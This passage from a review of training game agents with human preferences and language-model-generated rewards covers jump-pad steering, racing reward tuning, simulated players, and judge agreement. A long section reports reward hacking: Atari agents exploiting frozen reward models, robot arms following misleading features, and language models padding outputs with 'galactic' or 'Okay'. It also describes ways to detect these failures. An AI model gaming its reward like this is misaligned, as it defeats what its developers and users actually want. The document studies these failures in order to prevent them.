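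### Steering an agent to one jump pad

The Bleeding Edge study is closer to a studio's position, since the game's developer already had recordings of people playing. Jelley and colleagues trained their first agent on 9,875 hours of these recordings. It received only screen images and produced only controller inputs. In 1,000 test runs, it reached one of the three jump pads 56% of the time and used each in roughly the same proportion as people did, though it leaned towards the middle one.

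The researchers then chose 300 recordings, 100 for each pad, all with the character the agent would control. Fine-tuning on these raised the success rate to 89%. An agent trained on the 300 recordings alone succeeded about 80% of the time. If it missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind, while the agent with the broader training could turn round and try again. None of the 300 recordings showed a player doing this, so the agent presumably learned it from the thousands of hours of earlier recordings.

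Next, the researchers tried to make the agent use only the left pad, or only the right. A program, not a person, ranked the runs. It put runs that reached the chosen pad first, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none, with faster runs ranked higher within each group. Because these synthetic labels have an exact target, the study tests whether preferences can steer an imitation agent, not whether they can capture a person's taste.

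After about 100 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the program on more than 90% of the pairs from runs it had not trained on. The researchers estimate that a person could label that many in less than an hour. Because the program compared every possible pair, 100 comparisons required only about 15 runs. A designer whose preferences are vaguer and sometimes change would probably need more comparisons.

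Starting the reward model from the agent's own network made a large difference. The researchers also tried reward models that processed the screen with a random, untrained layer. For the right pad, these models got worse with more comparisons, until they agreed with the program only about 20% of the time, well below chance. Of the successful runs to the right pad, 84% came from a single one of the four starting points, and the researchers suspect that these models had learned to favour short runs from that spot instead of runs to the pad.

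In the final stage, the agent played 9,600 runs, about a day of play, and learned to use the left pad consistently. With the same amount of training for the right pad, it succeeded only about 40% of the time, although the two tasks look equally hard.

The fine-tuned agent's habits caused this. Half the runs began on the right-hand side of the island, but only 1% of the runs that reached the right pad had started there. The agent almost never earned a reward from those starting points, so the algorithm had almost nothing to reinforce. Fine-tuning had made the agent more reliable but less varied. The version from before fine-tuning learned to reach the left and right pads more evenly, but it learned slowly and ended with a lower success rate.

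The researchers fixed this by adding a stage they call preference fine-tuning. The reward model scores the runs already collected, and the agent imitates the best 20% of them before reinforcement learning begins. With this stage, the final agents reached the chosen pad in nearly every run, whether left or right.

They also tried the KL penalty and found that they didn't need it, probably because they let training change only the last part of the network. Together with the playhouse result, this suggests that a team may not need the penalty if it has another way to stop the agent from drifting.

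Before paying judges to compare clips, a studio can check whether the imitation agent ever attempts the behavior it wants. For example, a team making a racing game that wants clean passes could count how often the agent attempts one at each corner. If the count is zero at a corner, comparing clips won't help until the team adds recordings of people passing there.

### What refines the newest generalist agents

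Since 2025, several laboratories have built agents that play many games with one network. Nearly all begin with imitation, but few are then refined using human preferences. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) sorts such agents into those trained on large collections of recorded play, those that prompt an existing model without training it, and those refined with rewards from the game. It has no category for agents refined by people's judgements.

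Some game agents are trained mostly or entirely by imitation. *NitroGen* (2026) trained an agent on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games, using software to work out which buttons the players had pressed. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, used the same approach to build an agent with "recognizable human-like behavior", with AI teammates and controllable characters in mind. Only people can judge whether an agent meets that goal, but they supported the claim with descriptions of the agent's play rather than ratings from players.

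When there is a second stage, the reward usually comes from automatic checks. Luo and colleagues' agent, Gamer, first learned from recorded play, much of it from the role-playing game *Honkai: Star Rail*. It then practised while a program checked whether it had reached each quest milestone. On two side quests kept out of training, its success rate rose from 34.4% to 80.0% and from 47.9% to 83.6% over the later stages. The agent in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) copied a larger model's play and then trained on scores from 395 browser games.

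*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) trains a Minecraft agent on preference pairs, but no person expressed the preferences. Each pair consists of a successful attempt and a failed one from closely matching situations, and the game's records show which attempt succeeded. When a studio reads that an agent "learned from preferences", it should therefore check where those preferences came from.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) comes closest to using human preferences, though only indirectly. The team trained the agent mainly on recordings of people playing, then on tasks that a program could verify. The agent then practised by itself in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. One copy of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, proposed tasks. Another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent learned from those scores. The scoring instructions covered whether the agent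 finished the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. The team adjusted these instructions until the scores matched people's choices between pairs of attempts in a small set.

On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, where 50 was a passing score, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter and eventually passed them all. Its average score also exceeded that of experienced players. But the same model produced both these scores and the reward, so the scores show little more than that the agent did well on the learned reward. A separate test is more convincing. When the researchers gave the agent instructions by hand, it got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

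People had a larger part in testing SIMA 2 on its training games. For tasks that no program could check, five raters watched each video, because raters don't always agree on whether the agent succeeded. *GTAGym* (2026) notes that Lumine, another recent agent, also relies on human evaluation for its tasks. In both cases, people mainly judged whether the agent completed its task, as in the playhouse.

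Laboratories prefer automatic checks because they cost almost nothing per run and can be repeated as often as needed. They suit agents that gather wood or open a menu. A studio that wants a fair opponent, or a companion that doesn't annoy the player, would still have to add the preference stage itself.

These agents could make that stage easier to reach. A studio with an unreleased game has no recordings of players to imitate, and Jelley and colleagues suggest starting from a model trained on similar games. NitroGen offers some support for this idea, since its success rate on games it had not seen was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of models trained from scratch. That result concerns completing tasks, so it doesn't show how well preferences could then shape the pretrained agent's style.

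## Using language models to turn a designer's words into rewards

A designer who wants a different opponent usually describes it in a sentence, which an engineer then turns into a reward. Several research teams have used a language model for the engineer's step, either to adjust the weights in an existing reward or to write the reward's code. A person or an automated system still has to check whether the trained agent matches the designer's description, and the methods differ most in how they do this.

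### Adjusting the weights of a racing reward

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, a 2025 study from the game publisher Electronic Arts, tested the simplest version. Its reward for each step is a weighted sum of four terms:

reward = w₁ × speed + w₂ × leaving the road + w₃ × position across the road + w₄ × following the track

Engineers program the terms once, and only the weights change. The loop works like this:

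1. The designer writes a goal, in this case to drive as fast as possible without falling off the track.
2. A program sends the goal and a description of each term to o3, a language model from OpenAI, which returns four weights.
3. A standard algorithm trains an agent with those weights.
4. The agent attempts 50 laps. The program records how many it completes, how often it leaves the road or runs out of time, and how fast it drives. The team repeats this with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run.
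5. The program sends the statistics back to the language model, along with all the earlier weights, and the model proposes new ones.

A human expert did the same job with the same written summaries. The table gives the share of laps completed and the share that ran out of time. In the remaining attempts, the car left the road.

| Round | Model: completed | Model: out of time | Expert: completed | Expert: out of time |
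|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 12.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 1.2% | 13.6% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 6.0% | 66.0% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 1.2% | 86.8% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 4.8% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 4.8% | 26.0% | 52.0% |

The study's abstract gives 9% instead of 12.4% for the model's first guess, and *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) repeats the 9%. With either figure, nearly all of the model's improvement came from seeing one set of statistics.

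Chance may explain much of the expert's collapse in round five, which would make it weaker evidence against hand-tuning. An appendix lists a series of weights and results that matches the expert's rounds almost throughout. Between rounds four and five, only the penalty for leaving the road changed, from 50 to 100. The average then fell to 13 completed laps out of 50, with a standard deviation of 21.68 between seeds. Only one set of five results fits both numbers: 50, 15, 0, 0 and 0. Differences that large suggest that each seed was a separately trained agent. If so, the same weights produced one agent that completed every lap and three that completed none.

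The study gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 32% for that round, treating the 250 laps as independent. With only five agents, the real uncertainty is much larger. This uncertainty also affects the model's results, so the rise from 73.6% to 80.4% over the later rounds is weak evidence that the model kept improving the weights.

A studio would keep the best agent rather than the last one, and the expert's best agent beat the model's by 93.6% to 80.4%. The two agents' successful laps took almost the same time. The model's advantage is that it produced a usable agent after one round without an expert. The researchers hope to use the loop to retune agents automatically when a game's levels or physics change, but they didn't change the game during the experiment.

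Neither the model nor the expert saw the car drive, and no designer or player judged the driving. That hardly matters for this goal, because the car's time and the number of times it left the road measure most of it. For a goal like "hard to beat but fair", someone would first have to find statistics that reveal unfair driving. The researchers tried showing single images of the car to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, but found this not yet robust enough for adjusting rewards.

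### Writing the whole reward for Gran Turismo

Ma and colleagues at Sony AI went further and had a language model write the reward functions themselves. In each of four rounds:

1. The model writes ten reward functions from the one-sentence instruction, and a filter keeps five.
2. The program trains an agent with each of the five.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents two at a time, which makes ten comparisons.
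4. The program ranks the agents with the Bradley–Terry model, and a person watches the winner and writes comments on it.
5. The comments go into the instructions for the next ten reward functions.

The person therefore sees one agent per round instead of five or ten. GPT-4.1 compares the agents using up to three minutes of each one's driving, cut into 15-second clips. For each pair of clips, it receives the images and game data, such as the cars' positions, and describes what both agents did. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent. Ties are not allowed.

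The filter tries to save training time by rejecting reward functions that conflict with earlier comparisons. It computes the reward that each new function would have given to the recorded driving, then scores the function as

(comparisons it agrees with − comparisons it disagrees with) ÷ all comparisons

A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the score needed about 100 comparisons to predict GPT-4.1's preferences between agents comfortably better than chance. Each run collected at most 40, so the filter probably contributed little.

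As the first section reported, the final agents stayed within the limits far more reliably when a person wrote the comments than when a language model did. The comparison is not entirely fair to the language model, because the researchers told it to describe the driving without saying whether any behaviour was good or bad. As far as the published instructions show, the person had no such restriction. Some of the difference may therefore come from whether the comments included criticism rather than from who wrote them.

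The language model identified what to reward with little difficulty. All 200 reward functions that the researchers analysed included terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 59% rewarded clean overtaking. After the researchers adjusted the weights, the functions gave almost the same pattern of rewards as the best one. The remaining difficulty is mostly in setting the weights, which the Electronic Arts loop also tries to do.

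Two rewards can agree about nearly all recorded driving and still produce agents that drive differently, because a newly trained agent gets into situations that the recordings don't contain. The researchers retrained agents with two of these adjusted rewards. One agent improved, while the other finished races in better positions but collided more.

Training an agent also takes longer than writing its rewards. A production version of GT Sophy takes about ten days to train on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The trial agents had a fifth of that training, so each one would take about two days. Even with all five agents training at once, a designer would wait more than a week for four rounds, and then another ten days for the final agent.

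The system also produced more unusual styles, including an agent that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible. Each took only one run to satisfy the people who checked. But all the measured races were against the game's built-in opponents, and human drivers may react differently to the same pass.

### Letting people choose between the results

People can also compare the finished agents, and the language model then uses their choices to rewrite the reward. This avoids training a reward model on thousands of clips.

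In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write six reward functions per round for simulated robots. A person watched a video of each resulting agent and picked the best and the worst. The program then sent the language model the code for those two, with a record of how the rewards had changed during training, and prompted it for six more reward functions.

Five rounds of this need the equivalent of 49 comparisons. In tests with synthetic labels, the method beat three ways of training a reward model on all seven of the harder tasks, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons. It saves human effort, but the language model starts with a description of the task, part of the environment's code and a great deal of general knowledge, and the system has to train 30 agents to produce the videos. People also wait several hours between rounds.

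In the test most useful to game designers, a human-like figure had to "jump like a real human", a task with no score. The most common result was a figure that raised one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump if the program only checks whether the figure leaves the ground. In the first round, a volunteer rejected this in favour of a figure that tried to jump with both legs but never got off the ground. A program that measured height would have discarded that attempt, but it led to a figure that, by the fifth and sixth rounds, bent both legs and lowered its body before it jumped.

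Seventeen of 20 new volunteers then preferred this jump to the best one the language model had produced without feedback. They all judged the same two videos, so the vote shows that this jump was better, but not how often the method would succeed if another volunteer made the choices.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) kept a larger collection of reward functions. GPT-4 either changed one term of an existing function or combined terms from two, and the program trained 16 new agents per round. Ten people each compared 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and ticked boxes for what was good and what needed work. The program turned their choices into Elo ratings, as used to rank chess players, and favoured the highest-rated functions when choosing which ones GPT-4 would modify next.

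For a simulated driving task, a new group of judges compared the best agents from several methods:

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| Reward written by GPT-4, with human choices | 1575 |
| Same method, with an automatic score instead of people | 1529 |
| Reward written by experts | 1397 |

On the usual Elo scale, the agent trained with human choices would win about 74% of comparisons against the agent trained on the experts' reward, and 48% against the human driver. These results are better evidence than a rating from the people who guided the training, because the judges were new.

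Judges who watch half a minute of driving can easily miss a weakness, though. When the researchers used the best reward to train a new agent in heavier traffic, the agent lasted 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the agent's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which a better reward would not fix.

### Replacing players with simulated ones

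Both methods still need people to watch videos every round. An alternative that takes less human effort is to have language models play the game and rate how enjoyable it is. *PREFER* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with card games. Its system changes the game's rules to suit a player without changing the agents, so its results are evidence about simulated players, not about training opponents.

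The players are language models told to act as one of five personas, such as the Thrill Seeker or the Social Lubricator. After a game, a model with the same persona rates 12 aspects of the experience, such as curiosity and challenge. In a separate request, it rates from 1 to 10 how much the persona would like to play again. A simple formula, fitted to other games, estimates how much each aspect matters to each persona. The system then changes a rule to improve an aspect that matters, and the simulated player plays the new version.

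Simulated players gave the original games an average rating of 2.927 and the revised games 3.333, which is 9.2% above the 3.053 for the best competing method. On the rating scale, 3 means "unlikely to replay" and 5 means neutral, so the average player was still unlikely to replay the revised games. Ratings improved for 39 of the 150 combinations of game and persona, stayed the same for 107 and fell for 4. More than half of the total improvement came from the Thrill Seeker persona.

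Every rating came from a language model with the same persona as the simulated player, and Chai and colleagues leave studies with human players for later. The 9.2% therefore shows that the system can raise the ratings given by its own simulated players.

Models from different companies also rated identical play differently. In a recorded game of Authors, the player made 26 successful requests for cards and won 13–0. One model rated the experience 7 because progress was smooth, while another rated it 2 because it offered little challenge or uncertainty. Real players might have the same two reactions, but the ratings don't show how many would have each.

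The models agreed better about which games were good overall. When four models sorted the games into high, middle and low groups, the fifth put games from neighbouring groups in the same order between 78% and 96% of the time. This agreement could still reflect a shared bias. Without a persona, each model's weighting of a game's aspects resembled the Social Lubricator's least. A studio that relied on such models might undervalue a game that people play mainly for company.

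### How often models and people agree about play

Ma and colleagues' experiment is again the most relevant test for a studio training an opponent, because people and GPT-4.1 compared the same pairs of racing agents using the same instruction. GPT-4.1 agreed with individual people 74.14% of the time, while people agreed with each other 78.54% of the time.

Ma and colleagues treat the human figure as an upper limit for the model, but a model could exceed it. Suppose each pair has one right answer and every person independently finds it with probability *p*. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

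p² + (1 − p)² = 0.7854

which gives a *p* of about 88%. A model that was always right would agree with people 88% of the time. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1 was right about 82% of the time. These are rough estimates, because some pairs are harder than others and some disagreements are about taste.

GPT-4.1 depended heavily on the game's data, such as positions and speeds. It agreed with people 71.48% of the time when given only that data, but 62.96% when given only video, which was all the people had. Studios can usually record this data from their own games, so needing it is a smaller obstacle for them than for outside researchers.

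Models do better at judging how far a player got, which is easier to define than sportsmanship. In *PlaySuite* (2026), six people watched 60 gameplay videos and rated progress on a five-level scale. They were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time. Two models came close, at 90.4% and 91.6%, while two others reached 77.3% and 81.2%. This measure is lenient, since random answers spread evenly over the five levels would be within one level 52% of the time.

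Other studies compare automatic and human judgements of whole games instead of agents. *GameAnything* (2026) tested an automatic evaluator on 40 games made by six AI models. Its scores correlated at 0.87 with those of two human judges and put the six models in the same order. *SWE-Game* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.829 between a model's and people's scores for visual quality on 200 clips. Neither result shows whether a model can tell a fair opponent from an unfair one.

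Models can also agree with people about averages but judge single cases poorly. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), a study of videos made with code, not game play, found that models ranked the video-making systems much as people did but agreed with people on only about 70% to 73% of individual pairs. When people considered both videos in a pair bad, the models gave them the same average score as other videos. A studio comparing five racing agents could have the same problem, since one will always rank first even if all five are unfair.

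Asking the model again won't help if it makes the same mistake every time, and an agent trained on its verdicts could learn to exploit that mistake. Sony's loop limits the harm from such mistakes because no agent trains directly on GPT-4.1's verdicts. The loop uses them to select which agent a person watches next and to help filter which reward functions to train. If all five agents in a round are unfair, the person can say so in the comments, and the next ten reward functions can address it.

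## How training on preferences goes wrong and how to notice

An agent that trains directly on a reward model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes these failures in detail for agents trained on nine Atari games. As in the 2017 experiments, the agents could not see the game scores.

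### Nine games with a hidden score

The agents first imitated an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine sessions of each game. They then trained on a reward model in much the same way as Christiano and colleagues' agents, though with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The labelling schedules ranged from 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Most labels were synthetic, but in some runs contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared the clips.

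The researchers chose three of the games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because an agent without demonstrations rarely scores points in them by chance. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Across the games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

According to the study's abstract, agents trained on demonstrations and comparisons beat agents that only imitated the tester in seven of the nine games. In the results section, the number is eight, and Private Eye is the only exception. In that game, comparisons seriously hurt performance unless a program also added labels ranking the tester's clips above the agent's.

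The researchers call the agents' play in Pong and Enduro superhuman, meaning better than the tester's. That was a low standard in Pong, where the tester averaged −8, a losing score.

### What happened when the labelling stopped

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took the one from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent didn't do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, even though getting well-informed rewards from the first step should have made the game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its true score plummeted during training while the predicted reward rose.

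The researchers attribute the problem partly to their reward models' timing, which was usually accurate over long stretches of play but only roughly right about which moment earned the points. Suppose a coin is worth 100 points, and the model predicts 5 points for each of the 20 steps before the player takes it. Any clip in which the player walks up and takes the coin gets the correct total. But an agent that hovers next to the coin for 1,000 steps collects 5,000 points of predicted reward without earning any points in the game.

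If labelling continues, judges soon see clips of the agent hovering and reject them, which changes the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they had frozen the reward model. Even with continued labelling, the true score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. A studio that shipped a version of the agent saved during one of these dips would release a bad agent despite its high predicted reward.

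A reward model from an earlier project is also frozen, so a studio that reuses last year's model to train this year's opponent needs to collect new labels as the opponent learns.

### When judges reward something other than the score

In most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on synthetic labels. They did better in the shooting game Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. There was only one full run per game with human labels, so chance may account for some of this, but the researchers could also see what had gone wrong:

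- In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges punished deaths, for which the game deducts nothing. The agent became passive.
- Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes. When the researchers put errors into synthetic labels, rates like these did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

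The judges also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They probably meant to encourage this, but they created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless routine because the reward model kept rewarding it. The agent in the earlier pacing example fell into the same kind of trap. The contractors were instructed to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, so instructions alone did not prevent this.

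Encouraging partial progress sometimes works. It helped the 2017 Enduro agent, and Ibarz and colleagues think it explains the better result in Beamrider.

### Four causes of a bad agent

When an agent trained on human comparisons gets a low score, Ibarz and colleagues consider four explanations:

1. The reward model fits the labels badly.
2. The reward model is fine, but the policy fails to earn much reward from it.
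3. The labels contain mistakes.
4. The judges want something other than what the score measures.

Synthetic labels come straight from the score, so they rule out the third and fourth explanations. If an agent does well with synthetic labels and badly with human ones, the problem is probably in the human labels. The researchers can then add random errors to the synthetic labels at the rate people make them. If the agent still does well, mistakes are not the main problem, and the judges probably wanted something other than a high score. By this reasoning, the judges' interest in hitting the ball explains the Pong result better than careless labelling does.

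To check the reward model, the researchers plotted its predicted reward against the true score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two agree, the points lie on a straight line. In Q\*bert, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over short stretches, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the score well over long ones.

The reward model's success at predicting labels is a less reliable guide. In Enduro, its loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, but the agent still played well. Enduro's score depends continuously on speed, so the synthetic labeller picked a winner even between nearly identical clips. The model couldn't predict those choices, but it learned that crashes were bad, which mattered far more.

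Even correct comparisons don't record how much better one clip is than another. In the submarine game Seaquest, bringing a full load of divers to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies, but the comparisons didn't show how much more. The agent also faced only a small penalty for ending the game, so it stayed underwater and kept shooting. It scored about 500, while a similar agent trained on demonstrations and the game's real score reached 12,400.

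A studio training a racing opponent would need to have judges compare light bumps with pile-ups, so that the reward model can learn which is worse.

### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

A reward model can predict nearly every label correctly and still be wrong, because it may have learned something that merely accompanies good play. The same confusion occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning, for example in *Procgen*'s CoinRun, a platform game for testing agents. As *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains, the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

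Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem with simulated robot arms. They trained each reward model on 52,326 synthetic comparisons, then tested it on comparisons from other runs:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy | Agent's success with the learned reward | Agent's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
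| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Faster movement had gone with slightly higher reward in the labelled runs, and the agent took this weak pattern to an extreme. In the feeding task, the robot pushed the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In nearly all the labelled runs, the robot had approached from the front, where moving further forward always brought the spoon closer, so the reward model had learned that further forward was better.

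A racing reward could go wrong in the same way. If the labelled passes all leave between zero and two metres beside the other car, the rule "more room is better" fits every label. The agent with the highest predicted reward might then drive through the gravel to leave more room when it overtakes.

Such a fault barely lowers the reward model's accuracy on old clips. If one test pair in 500 shows a car in the gravel and the model gets all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points. But an agent trained on that reward may make most of its passes through the gravel. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5%.

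Their way of telling a bad reward from bad training would also work in a game studio. They used the reward model to score both the agent it had trained and an agent known to be good. In the reaching task, the spinning agent scored 45.0 and the good agent only 3.4, so the reward was at fault. For a simulated running robot, the reward model trained on the largest set of comparisons gave the trained agent 191 and the good agent 816, so the fault lay with the training algorithm, which had failed to find the better way of running.

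They also measured how much the predicted reward changed when each input changed slightly, and found that the reaching model rewarded speed. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching agent but didn't help the feeding agent, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the model needed.

Removing too much from the reward model's input causes a different failure. When the reward model for feeding had no information about where the food went, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same limited input but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. If judges can see that the car ahead braked early but the reward model's input leaves that out, training will fit the judges' answers to some other feature.

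### Whether continued labelling is enough

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that collecting human feedback throughout training was effective against reward hacking in Atari, but Tien and colleagues later had less success with this approach. They added comparisons of the latest agent's behaviour in each of 50 rounds. The reward model continued to predict the labels well, but the agent continued to fail. A penalty for drifting away from the labelled behaviour made things worse. Their labels were error-free, so careless judging can't explain why their results differed from those in Atari. One possible reason is that they kept adjusting the same agent after it had learned bad habits.

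Experiments with language models support that explanation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and training, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Each round reduced the gap between the predicted reward and the simulated judges' reward, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some exploitation remained after the fourth. The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy each time from the version trained only by imitation. Policies that carried on from the previous round had trouble recovering once they started exploiting the reward model.

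Retraining the reward model can even reinforce its errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's output determines the reward model's next training data, so a policy that exploits a mistake also fills that data with examples of it. In their small simulations, this was most likely to make training fail when the reward model was too small to represent what the simulated judge wanted.

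One remedy uses recent changes in the reward model as a warning. If retraining has just lowered the score for some behaviour, the reward model was probably overrating it and may still be, so the policy should favour it less. In a test with a small language model, this method gave a modest improvement over ordinary retraining. Another language model preferred its answers 242 times and those from ordinary retraining 201 times, with 374 ties.

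In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a much more capable language model to write stories and reply to counselling patients. When they kept the reward model fixed during training, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", and about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay". The predicted reward rose throughout, while scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell.

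They then tried to repair the counselling reward model by supplementing its original 30,000 or so comparisons with about 15,000 aimed at the tricks they had found. A new policy trained against this model also exploited it, mostly with different tricks. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.48% before the repair and 78.61% after it, so test accuracy did not reveal either problem.

Looking for tricks during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent replies and could propose one new penalty, such as one for asking several questions at once. A second language model checked every reply and deducted half a point for each penalty that applied. Late in training, the counselling agent averaged 3.84 on the benchmark, compared with 3.39 without penalties. The model that proposed the penalties also scored this benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the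 penalties also helped when two other models did the scoring.

Game agents therefore still seem to need continued labelling, but the 2018 result is no longer a good reason to think that labelling is enough. It is uncertain how far the newer results apply to games. Wolf's and Gauthier's teams used small models and simulated judges. Baldo and colleagues tested a single repair, using automatically chosen pairs rather than people labelling throughout training. None of the three repeated the Atari experiment with a modern game agent and human judges.

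### Finding the fault without a score

Ibarz and colleagues could detect reward hacking because the predicted reward rose while the Atari score fell. A studio that wants an opponent to be "hard to beat but fair" would see only the predicted reward rise. It has no score for fairness, so it can't generate synthetic labels or compare predicted fairness with actual fairness.

Researchers can also use a score to decide what counts as a failure. The Pong judges' preference for hitting the ball was a fault because the researchers were measuring points, but it would have been partly right for a designer who wanted a patient practice partner. Even an Atari score is not always a sufficient standard. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that researchers often change a game's rewards or observations to make it learnable, and so replace the true objective with a stand-in. The Seaquest agent stayed underwater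 partly because the researchers had hidden the ends of games from it.

Without a score, the studio has to rely on people who did not provide the training labels to judge the agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system on held-out human judgements, however high its predicted reward. The table below adapts the earlier diagnosis to this situation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
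|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward rises, but held-out judges like the agent less | The agent exploits the reward model | Show judges the latest clips with the highest predicted reward | Label those clips, retrain on all labels so far, and restart the agent from an earlier version |
| The agent plays badly, and a good recorded run gets a higher predicted reward | The policy optimises badly | Train again with other random seeds | Train for longer or add demonstrations |
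| The reward model often mispredicts new labels, even for familiar play | The model fits badly or lacks information that judges use | Compare its errors with how often judges contradict themselves | Collect more labels or add the missing information |
| Judges change their answers when a pair comes up again | The labels contain mistakes | Repeat some pairs in every session | Use clearer clips and get second opinions on hard pairs |
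| Judges approve of the agent, but the designer does not | The judges want something else | Have the designer label some of the same pairs | Rewrite the instructions and label again |
| The agent behaves well on familiar tracks and strangely on new ones | The reward follows a misleading feature | Change one feature at a time and watch the predicted reward | Add pairs in which that feature and good behaviour come apart |

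The check in the first row is useful because random clips can easily miss a trick that is still rare. If the agent uses the trick in 2% of clips, a judge who watches 20 random clips has a 67% chance of missing it (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and needs to watch about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sorting the clips by predicted reward puts a trick that earns a lot of that reward near the top of the list. Judges should still see some random clips, since sorting won't reveal good behaviour that the model undervalues, such as a careful pass that the agent has stopped attempting.

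A studio can also look for ways to exploit the reward before the agent finds them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a program that generates clips of things an agent might do and asks the user to judge them. In tests that included the Car Racing game, this method detected reward hacking before deployment. The tests used simulated users, so real people might find some of the clips harder to judge.

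For language models, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes an automatic alarm that measures how unusual the policy's outputs look inside the reward model. Developers can stop training when the outputs become too unusual. A game studio could try something similar, but the alarm would also go off if an agent invented a clever, fair overtaking move, so a person would have to watch the clip before deciding whether to stop training.

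If the studio already has an opponent that behaves acceptably, even a slow one, it can use that opponent as a reference. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, first train an agent on a reward that an engineer has written. Judges then compare the new agent's runs with the reference agent's, and a network learns a correction to add to the reward.

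When the written reward ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the correction can either raise the reward for the better run or lower it for the worse one. The method favours lowering it, because most reward hacking comes from rewarding some behaviour too much. In one example, a racing agent circles through the same checkpoints for points and never finishes. Lowering the reward for circling removes the incentive and leaves the rest of the engineer's reward unchanged. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although its judges were also simulated.

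## Judging agents from video when the goal is one sentence

A team that has to rely on judges instead of a score must decide how to collect and count their verdicts. The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 are a well-documented trial of how to do this. They used Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape made of blocks and build with them. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, and there were four of these tasks:

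- Find a cave without digging down to one, and end the attempt once inside. The time limit was three minutes.
- Make a "beautiful" waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it by ending the attempt while looking at it, within five minutes.
- Build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it without harming the village, also within five minutes.
- Build a house in the style of the village, again without harming it, and then show the house from all sides. This task allowed twelve minutes.

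Each task in the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition came with a short written description and no reward function. The organisers deliberately chose goals that a program can't easily check, as Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. Teams received recordings of people doing the tasks and could use any method, including hand-written rules.

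### Two videos from the same world

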